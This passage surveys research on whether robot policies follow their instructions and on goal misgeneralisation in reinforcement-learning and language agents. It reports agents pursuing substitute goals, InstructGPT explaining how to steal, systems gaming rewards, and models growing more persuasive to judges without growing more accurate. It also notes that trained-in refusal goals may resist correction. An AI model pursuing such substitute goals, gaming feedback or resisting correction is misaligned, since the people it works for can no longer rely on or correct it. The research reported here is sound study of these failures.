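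Removing the original task's object from one set of scenes doubled three models' average success at the new tasks, from 20 to 40 per cent. Some of this gain may come from there being fewer objects to confuse, but it shows that the robots could often do the new task when nothing in the scene prompted the old one.

### When the instruction retrieves a routine

A policy has to use the instruction to do well on the Goal tasks, so a vision shortcut can't explain failures there. Chen and colleagues examined these failures by testing π0.5 and Nvidia's vision-language-action model GR00T-N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO, which makes nuisance and counterfactual changes to all four sets. The table gives average success over the four sets.

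| Change | Old action still correct? | π0.5 (%) | GR00T-N1.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 96 | 93 |
| Instruction reworded | yes | 96 | 92 |
| Object looks different | yes | 87 | 77 |
| Objects swap places | no | 27 | 1 |
| Different task requested | no | 26 | 20 |

Someone who averaged the four kinds of change would get 59 per cent for π0.5 and miss the pattern completely.

These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. When a test changed the wording or the task, the published code still gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new task. Chen and colleagues fixed this and checked that the new tasks were feasible. A simple script that read the instruction and knew every object's exact position succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts on the Object set, compared with 11 per cent for π0.5.

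To see what π0.5 did when it failed, the researchers made a further 381 targeted changes and labelled each recording by hand. The robot carried out the original task in 52 per cent of the recordings and another task from its training in 15 per cent. Including a few recordings in which it mixed familiar tasks, it followed a familiar behaviour in 69 per cent. It followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27 per cent, and moved with no clear purpose in only 4 per cent. A second person labelled 117 of the recordings and agreed in 91 per cent of cases about whether the behaviour was familiar.

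The 69 per cent depends on the mix of changes. It rises to 87 per cent without two kinds of change for which a familiar movement could still be correct. The individual results are more revealing:

- When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial set, the robot used the old destination in all 30 attempts.
- When the instruction changed in several ways at once in the Goal set, it carried out a different training task in 21 of 30 attempts.
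- When the target object moved by 10 centimetres, it followed the object in 25 of 30 attempts.
- When the target swapped places with another object and the instruction stayed the same, it still chose as if nothing had moved in 25 of 30 attempts.
- When researchers swapped the objects and also moved the one in the target's old place by 10 centimetres, it followed that wrong object in all nine attempts.

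The policy therefore used its instruction to select a familiar routine and its camera to adjust that routine to small movements of whatever lay in the expected place. Chen and colleagues call this instruction-action binding. It also explains how a policy can do well on the ordinary Goal tasks. A score of 96 per cent among ten familiar commands implies high goal sensitivity, but a policy with only ten stored routines would achieve the same score.

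### Redirecting the arm from inside

π0.5 has a large network that processes the image and instruction, and a smaller action module that reads the result and generates movements. Chen and colleagues intercepted the internal state that passes between them. While the robot was doing one task, they replaced this state at every decision with one computed from the start of a different task, for which the target object was also on the table.

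In 109 of 200 runs, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object, compared with none of the 200 control runs that kept the original task's state. Success at the original task fell from all 200 runs to none. With GR00T-N1.7, the arm ended up nearer the other object in 121 of 200 runs.

The intervention shows that this state helps determine where the arm goes, but the effect varied widely between task pairs. With π0.5, the arm was redirected in 109 of 200 runs, and 25 of the 50 task pairs were redirected in all four runs while 21 were redirected in none. The robot also never completed the other task, which is unsurprising when the action module keeps receiving a picture from the start of another episode.

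The replacement state contained the other task's scene as well as its instruction, so this experiment can't separate their effects. A smaller test on recordings from a real robot swapped the two separately. A new instruction changed the predicted target in about three quarters of 48 cases, and a new image changed it in about a fifth.

### A lookup table fits the same data

The explanation for binding starts with two rules that a policy could learn. One finds the object named in the instruction and reaches for it. The other compares the instruction l with every training instruction l_j, picks the closest,

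k(l) = argmin_j d(l, l_j),

and performs the routine stored under that entry.

Suppose the plate is 20 centimetres to the robot's left in every demonstration of "pick up the plate". A policy that looks for the plate and one that always reaches 20 centimetres left would produce the same actions, so both would have zero training error. A thousand more demonstrations of the same kind would not favour either policy. Adding demonstrations with the plate on the right would favour the policy that looks, because one that used only the instruction would have to guess the side.

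The argument concerns the information in the data, so it applies to any imitation loss. Chen and colleagues work it out for flow matching, which both models use to learn to turn random noise into actions. The argument shows that narrow data allow a lookup table, but not that training will produce one. The evidence for that comes from the behaviour of the trained models. Increasing the share of the original demonstrations used in training from 25 to 100 per cent also left every counterfactual score at least 34 points below the score on the unchanged tasks.

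A parameterised skill of the kind da Silva and colleagues proposed maps tasks smoothly to policies, so an arm that has practised throws of 1 metre and 2 metres would produce a new throw for 1.4 metres. A lookup table would repeat the 1-metre throw. The two methods give almost the same results when examples are dense, but only the smooth map can produce a behaviour absent from its examples.

π0.5 seems to combine them. Within a routine it adjusts smoothly to the object's position, but between routines it jumps. The dart skill jumped too, between kinds of throw, but its classifier needed only the target's coordinates. A robot told to fetch the plate also has to find out where the plate is. Distance between instructions is a poor guide too. "Put the plate on the cabinet" is very close in wording to "put the bowl on the cabinet", and when told to do the former, π0.5 sometimes placed the bowl.

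### Four levels of novelty

Ambiguous training scenes should remove the vision shortcut, because they make the instruction necessary. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark on this principle and measured the ambiguity as scene entropy,

H = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s),

where s is the type of scene and t the task. RoboFollow's 75 training tasks share six types of scene, which gives 3.78 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks per scene. LIBERO has 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two.

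The benchmark has four levels and separates intent (whether the robot goes for the right object, place or movement) from execution (whether it completes that step). The table gives π0.5's results, averaged over four families of scene.

| Level | What is new | Intent (%) | Intent with an empty instruction (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing | 92.1 | 14.9 | 89.9 |
| L1 | positions of the objects | 56.0 | 8.0 | 49.6 |
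| L2 | combinations of familiar words | 38.5 | 14.3 | 27.2 |
| L3 | both | 36.1 | 12.0 | 22.5 |

The low scores with an empty instruction show that π0.5 no longer guessed the task from the scene. Its intent score still fell by more than half from L0 to L2, so preventing the vision shortcut was not enough. Poor execution explains little of the drop, because average execution scores stayed within about 3 points of intent scores. Other models did worse, and in the scenes about spatial relations, π0's intent score fell from 98.2 per cent to zero when the objects swapped places.

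On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions it was trained on and 6 of 40 with new ones. This comparison is weaker because the new instructions may also have been harder to carry out.

All nine models in the study learned from a fixed set of demonstrations that paired each instruction with a limited range of layouts. Guo and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, wordings and training steps, but not the range of layouts. Their results therefore don't show that π0.5 would still fail at L1 if its training data placed the same objects in many different positions.

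### Instructions about how to act

A person may also want to tell a robot how to do a task, for example to grasp a carrot by the green end. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) call such requests how-level instructions in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They collected failed attempts by several vision-language-action models and had another model write a correction for each. They then repeated each attempt from the same starting state with the correction, with a version that reversed its advice, or with no correction but a new random seed.

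Three general-purpose models had 390 failures between them. The correction led to success in 12.8 per cent of attempts, the reversed correction in 11.8 per cent, and simply trying again in 28.2 per cent. The retry had an advantage because the corrected attempts reused the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison with the reversed correction is fairer, and it suggests that these policies gained almost nothing from the correction's content.

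Park and colleagues suspected that the training data were responsible. Each demonstration normally has one instruction, which identifies the task and stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries an object. The researchers therefore kept the demonstrations and added to each segment a sentence describing how the robot moved. After training with these sentences, five models moved the robot in the direction given by the correction in about 84 per cent of cases. Models with the same amount of training on the original instructions did so in 53 per cent, when chance would give 50 per cent.

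Task success did not consistently rise, however, so Park and colleagues built a test in which the instruction contains information that the robot can't see. In one task, a transparent barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and only the instruction specifies which side is open. Every attempt that picked up the carrot went over the barrier. In two other tasks, which specified where to grasp an object or put it down, the retrained models were at or below chance. Each model had only 24 attempts per task, but a plausible reason for the results is that most of the training sentences describe the direction of movement and very few mention a part of an object.

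### Counterfactual demonstrations

Chen and colleagues tried to make a lookup table fail during training. Their method, equivariant counterfactual training, uses pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction l but different scenes, s and s′, that require different actions, a and a′. It adds the ordinary imitation losses for the two and updates the policy on both at once:

L(s, l, a) + L(s′, l, a′).

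In simulation, a program mirrors a recorded scene and the path of the robot's hand. It replays the mirrored path and keeps the demonstration if the task still succeeds.

When objects swapped places, average success was 59 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a π0.5 trained for equally long on the original data. The new data alone raised it to 56 per cent, so training on matched pairs added only about 3 points. On a second benchmark, CALVIN, the original recordings already included the same instruction in different scenes. Pairing these recordings raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58 to 76 per cent without new demonstrations, though each method was trained only once.

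The effect was much larger on a real arm, where every policy learned from 400 demonstrations. When all the demonstrations came from one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 30 when the demonstrations were spread over four layouts, and in 35 when pairing was added. Performance in the familiar layout dropped only slightly, from 40 successes out of 40 to 37. A policy trained on only one layout is an easy baseline to beat, but the result shows that varied demonstrations can help far more than repeated ones.

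The change also has to be visible in the camera image. In one early experiment, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The policy then had different actions for scenes that looked nearly the same, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent.

### Amplifying the instruction and pretraining the action module

Guidance strengthens the instruction's effect on the policy's actions without retraining. Fang and colleagues multiply the difference between the actions chosen with and without the instruction by a factor ω, then add it to the action chosen without the instruction. Diffusion subgoal planning does the same for goals. Suppose the requested object is on the left, but the policy would move 8 centimetres right without the instruction and 2 centimetres right with it. With ω = 1.5, the movement is 8 + 1.5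 × (2 − 8) = −1, so the arm moves 1 centimetre left.

On LIBERO-CF, guidance with a separately trained vision-only policy raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the right object from 30.8 to 46.3 per cent, and its success rate from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent. The rate at which it completed the original task fell further, from 60.9 to 36.2 per cent. Guidance therefore prevented many wrong actions without producing the right ones. If no episode completed both tasks, the share that completed neither grew from 26 to 42 per cent.

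Fang and colleagues tested a real robot on four tasks, with and without guidance, using zero, one or two demonstrations per task. With no demonstrations of these tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts without guidance and 8 of 40 with it. One demonstration per task raised these figures to 8 and 20, and two raised them to 22 and 30. Guidance helped in every case, but two demonstrations without guidance did slightly better than one with it.

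Guo and colleagues found that a similar technique made π0.5 worse on RoboFollow. With ω = 1.5, the model's intent score on familiar tasks in one family of scenes fell from 93.6 to 43.6 per cent. They suggest that in an ambiguous scene, the action produced without an instruction is a guess among many tasks, so the difference between it and the action produced with an instruction is mostly noise. That would explain why the technique works best where a single familiar task dominates.

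Lian and colleagues change the training objective instead. They reward the policy when the instruction is easier to predict from the image and the policy's planned action than from the image alone. On SimplerEnv, a simulated version of real-robot tests, success rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. On RoboFollow, Guo and colleagues found no benefit from this method at L1 to L3.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, trace the problem to the action module, which usually starts with random weights and learns from data where instructions vary far less than images do. They first train it to predict movements from images alone, then add the instruction. Their idea is that the module first learns which movements are plausible and then uses the instruction to choose among them, although training on images alone might seem likely to reinforce the vision shortcut.

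In a simulated picking task that required the policy to use its instruction, this first stage raised success with unseen objects from 56 to 84 per cent. When the environments were also unseen, success rose from 34 to 58 per cent. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 61 of 80 attempts with unseen objects, compared with 36 for π0.5, though the two systems differ in more than pretraining.

The LIBERO-PRO results in the same study are less convincing. Xu and colleagues report an average of 27 per cent for their method and 11 per cent for π0.5 across swapped objects and changed tasks, but Chen and colleagues measured 26 per cent for π0.5 after correcting the code. The score of 11 per cent includes almost no successes on changed tasks, as one would expect if the policy had received the original instructions. Different training could also explain the gap between the two π0.5 scores, but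 either way the comparison can't establish a clear advantage for Xu and colleagues' method.

### Data, architecture or the idea of conditioning?

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the training data. On the real arm, changing the layouts in the demonstrations raised successes from 3 to 30 out of 40, with the same network, loss and number of demonstrations. Adding sentences about movement taught policies to follow directions, even though the movements they learned from stayed the same. In both cases the policy learned the kind of distinction that the new data contained.

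Architecture clearly matters too, at least for rewording. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) studied VLA-Adapter, a small model whose success rate fell from 98 to 47 per cent when they paraphrased its instructions. In one experiment, they replaced one internal signal during paraphrased episodes with the signal produced by the original wording. Success rose from 60 to 96 per cent, so the action module could do the task but reacted badly to a slightly different signal. They then redesigned the model to take the instruction's meaning from a separate, frozen language encoder, which raised success with paraphrases from 47 to 71 per cent without any paraphrased training data. The same approach raised π0.5's score only from 74 to 76.

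They say the root cause is architectural, which is reasonable for this problem. But a paraphrase is a nuisance change, because the old action remains correct, so their experiments don't show that a new architecture would choose the right action when the plate and bowl swap places.

Better understanding of language and images isn't enough either. Guo and colleagues replaced the main network in one system with a model that answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, but the robot's intent score at L1 was still only 6.3 per cent. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes a related problem in world action models, which predict both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. In these models, a weak signal from the instruction competes with a signal associated with familiar behaviour. Adding a training objective that required the model to identify the right object under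 counterfactual instructions raised instruction following from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent. The architecture stayed much the same, and the improvement came largely from strengthening the existing instruction signal.

The failures refute the assumption that a policy will learn what a command means just because the command is one of its inputs. Networks that generate a policy's weights from the instruction can have the same problem, because they can also act as a lookup table, with a different set of weights for each familiar instruction. These results are not strong evidence against conditioning a policy on a goal, since the arm that succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts received its instruction in the same way as the one that succeeded in 3.

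All these policies learned from fairly narrow robot demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to the newest general-purpose language models when they control a robot directly. For policies trained on demonstrations, the amount of counterfactual training needed depends on how widely each new distinction generalises. Counterfactual training in simulation varied only the layout, yet average success on changed tasks also rose, from 21 to 28 per cent. In the Spatial set, when the instruction named a new destination, π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of 30 attempts before this training and 3 of 30 after it. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object, because every instruction in that set had named the same black bowl and the policy had never needed the word to choose an object.

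## Experiments on which goals agents pursue in unfamiliar environments

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent out of distribution but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. π0.5 did something like this when it skilfully carried out an old task instead of the one in its instruction. However, the best-known experiments use agents that receive no instruction, so their only goal is whatever goal they picked up in training.

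### Coins, spheres and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward matched the intended goal, but running right had earned just as much in training and was apparently easier to learn.

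In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

Goal misgeneralisation can do more damage than incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. In training, a partner always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, an ordinary failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could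 see its own rewards, whereas moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent that plans has learned a biased idea of what earns reward, a better model of the world can make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, so Shah and colleagues also require evidence that the agent could do the intended task, for example after a little extra tuning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines what its low-scoring agents did instead. In its version of the chest game, the test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had collected more than it needed.

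More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal, but only if the variation separates that goal from its substitute. CoinRun's levels already differed in almost everything except the coin's position, and agents went for the coin far more often when just 2 per cent of training levels had it in a random place. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in one corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

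### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of about 100 trials. Neither choice is wrong unless the designers intended one of them, but the result suggested that such agents' choices depend more on colour than on shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used more than 1,000 agents to examine whether agents pursue an object's colour or its shape. Shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects and simplified the mazes, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training differed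 only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels.

The proposed explanation is that the agent receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that learned to find its goal in the green channel can detect a green line, while one that uses the red channel detects only the yellow gem. Both methods work equally well in training. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent preference for colour therefore partly reflected which channel the agent happened to use.

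Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A few training runs can therefore miss goals that the same training occasionally produces.

### Mazes with one or two stages of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history shapes its later choices. Studying the whole history is useful because developers usually train large models in several stages. It also bears on the retargetability theorem, which cannot be used to estimate how likely any outcome is without information about the goals agents actually acquire.

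Brown and Young trained agents to reach a goal object in random mazes of 8 by 8 squares. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, coloured black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible objects. They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent further, one on each of the 8 red and black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for 108 agents in total. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

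These agents received only an image of the maze, with no goal input, so nobody could instruct a two-stage agent to return to its first goal.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent spent 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either. They then checked whether one score per object could explain an agent's choices, with

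Pr(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B).

If an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, both score gaps are 1, and the agent should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. An agent that preferred C to A would break the rule.

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs of objects predicted which object agents preferred in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers nearly 300 agents, including 190 that Brown and Young trained in mazes with an unrewarded distractor object. Training hadn't required such consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. Still, an agent that heads for whatever looks most like its training goal would also be consistent, so the result doesn't show that the agents represent goals internally. The agents also left most objects alone, and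 on average an object scored lower than the option of reaching neither object.

Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. The cross had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The pattern didn't hold for every object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about colour and shape.

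Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature had brought a reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

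### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences from a description of the training alone, without examining the network.

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 elsewhere.
2. Represent the agent by ten numbers w, the latent variables. The score of an object is v = φ·Sw, where the matrix S determines how strongly training affects each feature, and whether training on one feature changes the score of another.
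3. Turn the scores into predictions. With objects a and b in the maze, the chance of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / [exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1]. The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate each training stage by taking 100 steps that change w to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the predicted chance of reaching the training goal, and h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is largest when p is one half, so τ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The second stage starts from the w that the first one produced.
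5. Compare the predictions with what the real agents did, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error.

The whole model has 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, each of which has a network with 4.8 million weights.

Without a distractor, step 4 raises the training goal's score towards 1/τ, where it stops. The fitted τ is about 0.7, so the score stops at about 1.4 and the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81 per cent of the time. Each feature of the goal gets a share of the increase proportional to its strength. Suppose that crosses are four times as strong as red and diamonds, that all scores start at 0, that training on one feature doesn't affect the others, and that training stops at a score of 5.

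| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, the first stage raises red and diamond to 2.5 each. A red cross therefore scores 2.5 when the second stage begins, and training adds another 2.5, with 0.5 going to red and 2 to cross. As with the real agents, the old feature (diamond) persists, the shared one (red) grows and the new one (cross) stays weak. Reversing the order doubles the score for crosses.

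The old preference survives because an attraction to diamonds does not lower the agent's reward in second-stage mazes that have no diamonds. In the model, the score for diamonds would fall if the second stage included diamonds as distractors, because going to one would reduce the chance of reaching the goal. One way to remove an old goal is therefore to include it in the new training without rewarding it.

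Brown and Young measured the error of each prediction by its KL divergence from the observed choices, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Method | Error on training histories left out of the fit |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Only the last training goal counts | 0.207 |
| All goals count, but not their order | 0.155 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |

Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices leave an error of 0.092, the lowest that any such scores could reach, so the model closes more than three quarters of the gap between guessing and that minimum. When fitted only to one-stage agents, the model still predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, against 0.264 for the version based only on the last goal, so earlier training clearly matters. The order of training seems to matter little overall, although it does affect goals that share a feature.

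The model also predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, or 79.0 per cent on a measure that ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Ignoring those episodes can't reverse a prediction, so the lower figure must come from additional pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object.

The model can predict how a new training history will affect agents' reactions only to objects whose features it already covers, so it can't predict how they will react to a yellow star until someone has tested agents on yellow objects and on stars. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per training history. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, the single seed is a weakness, though the trends across many histories are much more reliable than the result for any one agent.

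### Does a goal input prevent the problem?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that an agent given its goal in words should largely avoid goal misgeneralisation. Their language agents combine a language model with written records of the agent's goals, beliefs and plans. If colour and shape always go together in training, an agent can't learn from rewards which one matters, but a person can tell it. A language model also contains the information that keys are for opening chests, so an agent that uses one has no reason to hoard them.

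A sentence could supply the information missing from CoinRun's training, that the goal is the coin and not the end of the level. But the agent has to learn what the sentence means, and training can leave that just as ambiguous. If every episode with the command "get the coin" ended at the right-hand wall, the agent could learn to read the command as "run right". Instruction-action binding in robots is an example of this kind of misreading.

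Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, tested how an agent interprets an ambiguous command. Their agent received one word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and had to walk up to the matching object out of two in a simulated room. Some invented words, such as "dax", always referred to an object of one colour and shape, such as a black pencil, and the agent saw no other black objects or pencils. The researchers then gave it the command "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork.

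An agent that had otherwise learned eight colour words and no shape words strongly preferred the fork, which matched in colour. An agent that had learned eight words of each kind also strongly preferred the fork, although one might have expected no preference. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words preferred the pencil. The command was the same each time, but how the agent interpreted it depended on the other commands in training. This is direct evidence that a goal input can move the ambiguity from the goal to the interpretation of the command.

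Hill and colleagues' agent knew no language before training, whereas a pretrained model has seen "line" and "gem" in countless contexts. That should help a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue the intended goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early large language model, a written instruction to evaluate expressions and ask the user for any unknown values, along with ten examples that each had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was. The instruction told it to answer once it knew all the values, but the examples also fitted the rule "always ask something first". A current model would be unlikely to make that mistake.

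*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which a language model received its goal in the prompt and had to move through a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the key had no use, the model's success rate was 71.4 per cent, lower than on matching grids without a key. The paper suggests that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal doesn't always override this association. The model still reached its goal in most attempts, so the key was more of a distraction than a replacement goal. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered this very mistake unlikely.

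A command also leaves open any part of the goal that it cannot express. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger built a simple environment in which a goal input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment acted as unintended commands.

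A goal input therefore helps most when the agent has learned from varied experience what the command means, and when the command distinguishes the intended goal from the alternatives. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that stating goals in language "effectively eliminates" the worry is too strong. A cleaner test would train otherwise identical agents with and without a goal input on the same ambiguous levels, then test them on levels where the cues are separated.

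### Bad commands and harmful ones

An agent that interprets every command correctly can still do something nobody wanted if the command is wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead, which would be perfect obedience for an agent that accepts reward functions as commands.

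Some argue that commands in words avoid the problem, because a language model can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it. That is probably right for bricks, but such commands help less when people can't easily tell whether they got what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. Measures of controllability wouldn't reveal such a problem, because they compare behaviour with the command instead of with what the person wanted.

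*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a person can give a bad command and the agent can also misinterpret it. For example, someone might tell a robot to clear the table when they mean only the dirty plates, and the robot might have learned that clearing a table means putting everything in the bin.

Harmful commands raise a different problem, because the agent may do exactly what the person asked. Shah and colleagues' last example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. They count this as goal misgeneralisation because the model had learned to be informative even when that was harmful. But it had done what the user asked, and making it more controllable would only have made it more useful to someone planning a theft.

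Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate only the risk of people losing control of AI, not the risk of deliberate misuse, but they do suggest adding standing rules in plain language, such as not harming people. Such a rule can stop a malicious user only if the user can't remove it, so the agent has to put some goals above its current command. If those goals come from training, they can generalise badly too. They may also persist through later training, as the first-stage goals did in Brown and Young's mazes. That would make it harder for someone to train the agent out of refusing harmful commands, but also harder for a developer to correct a mistaken refusal.
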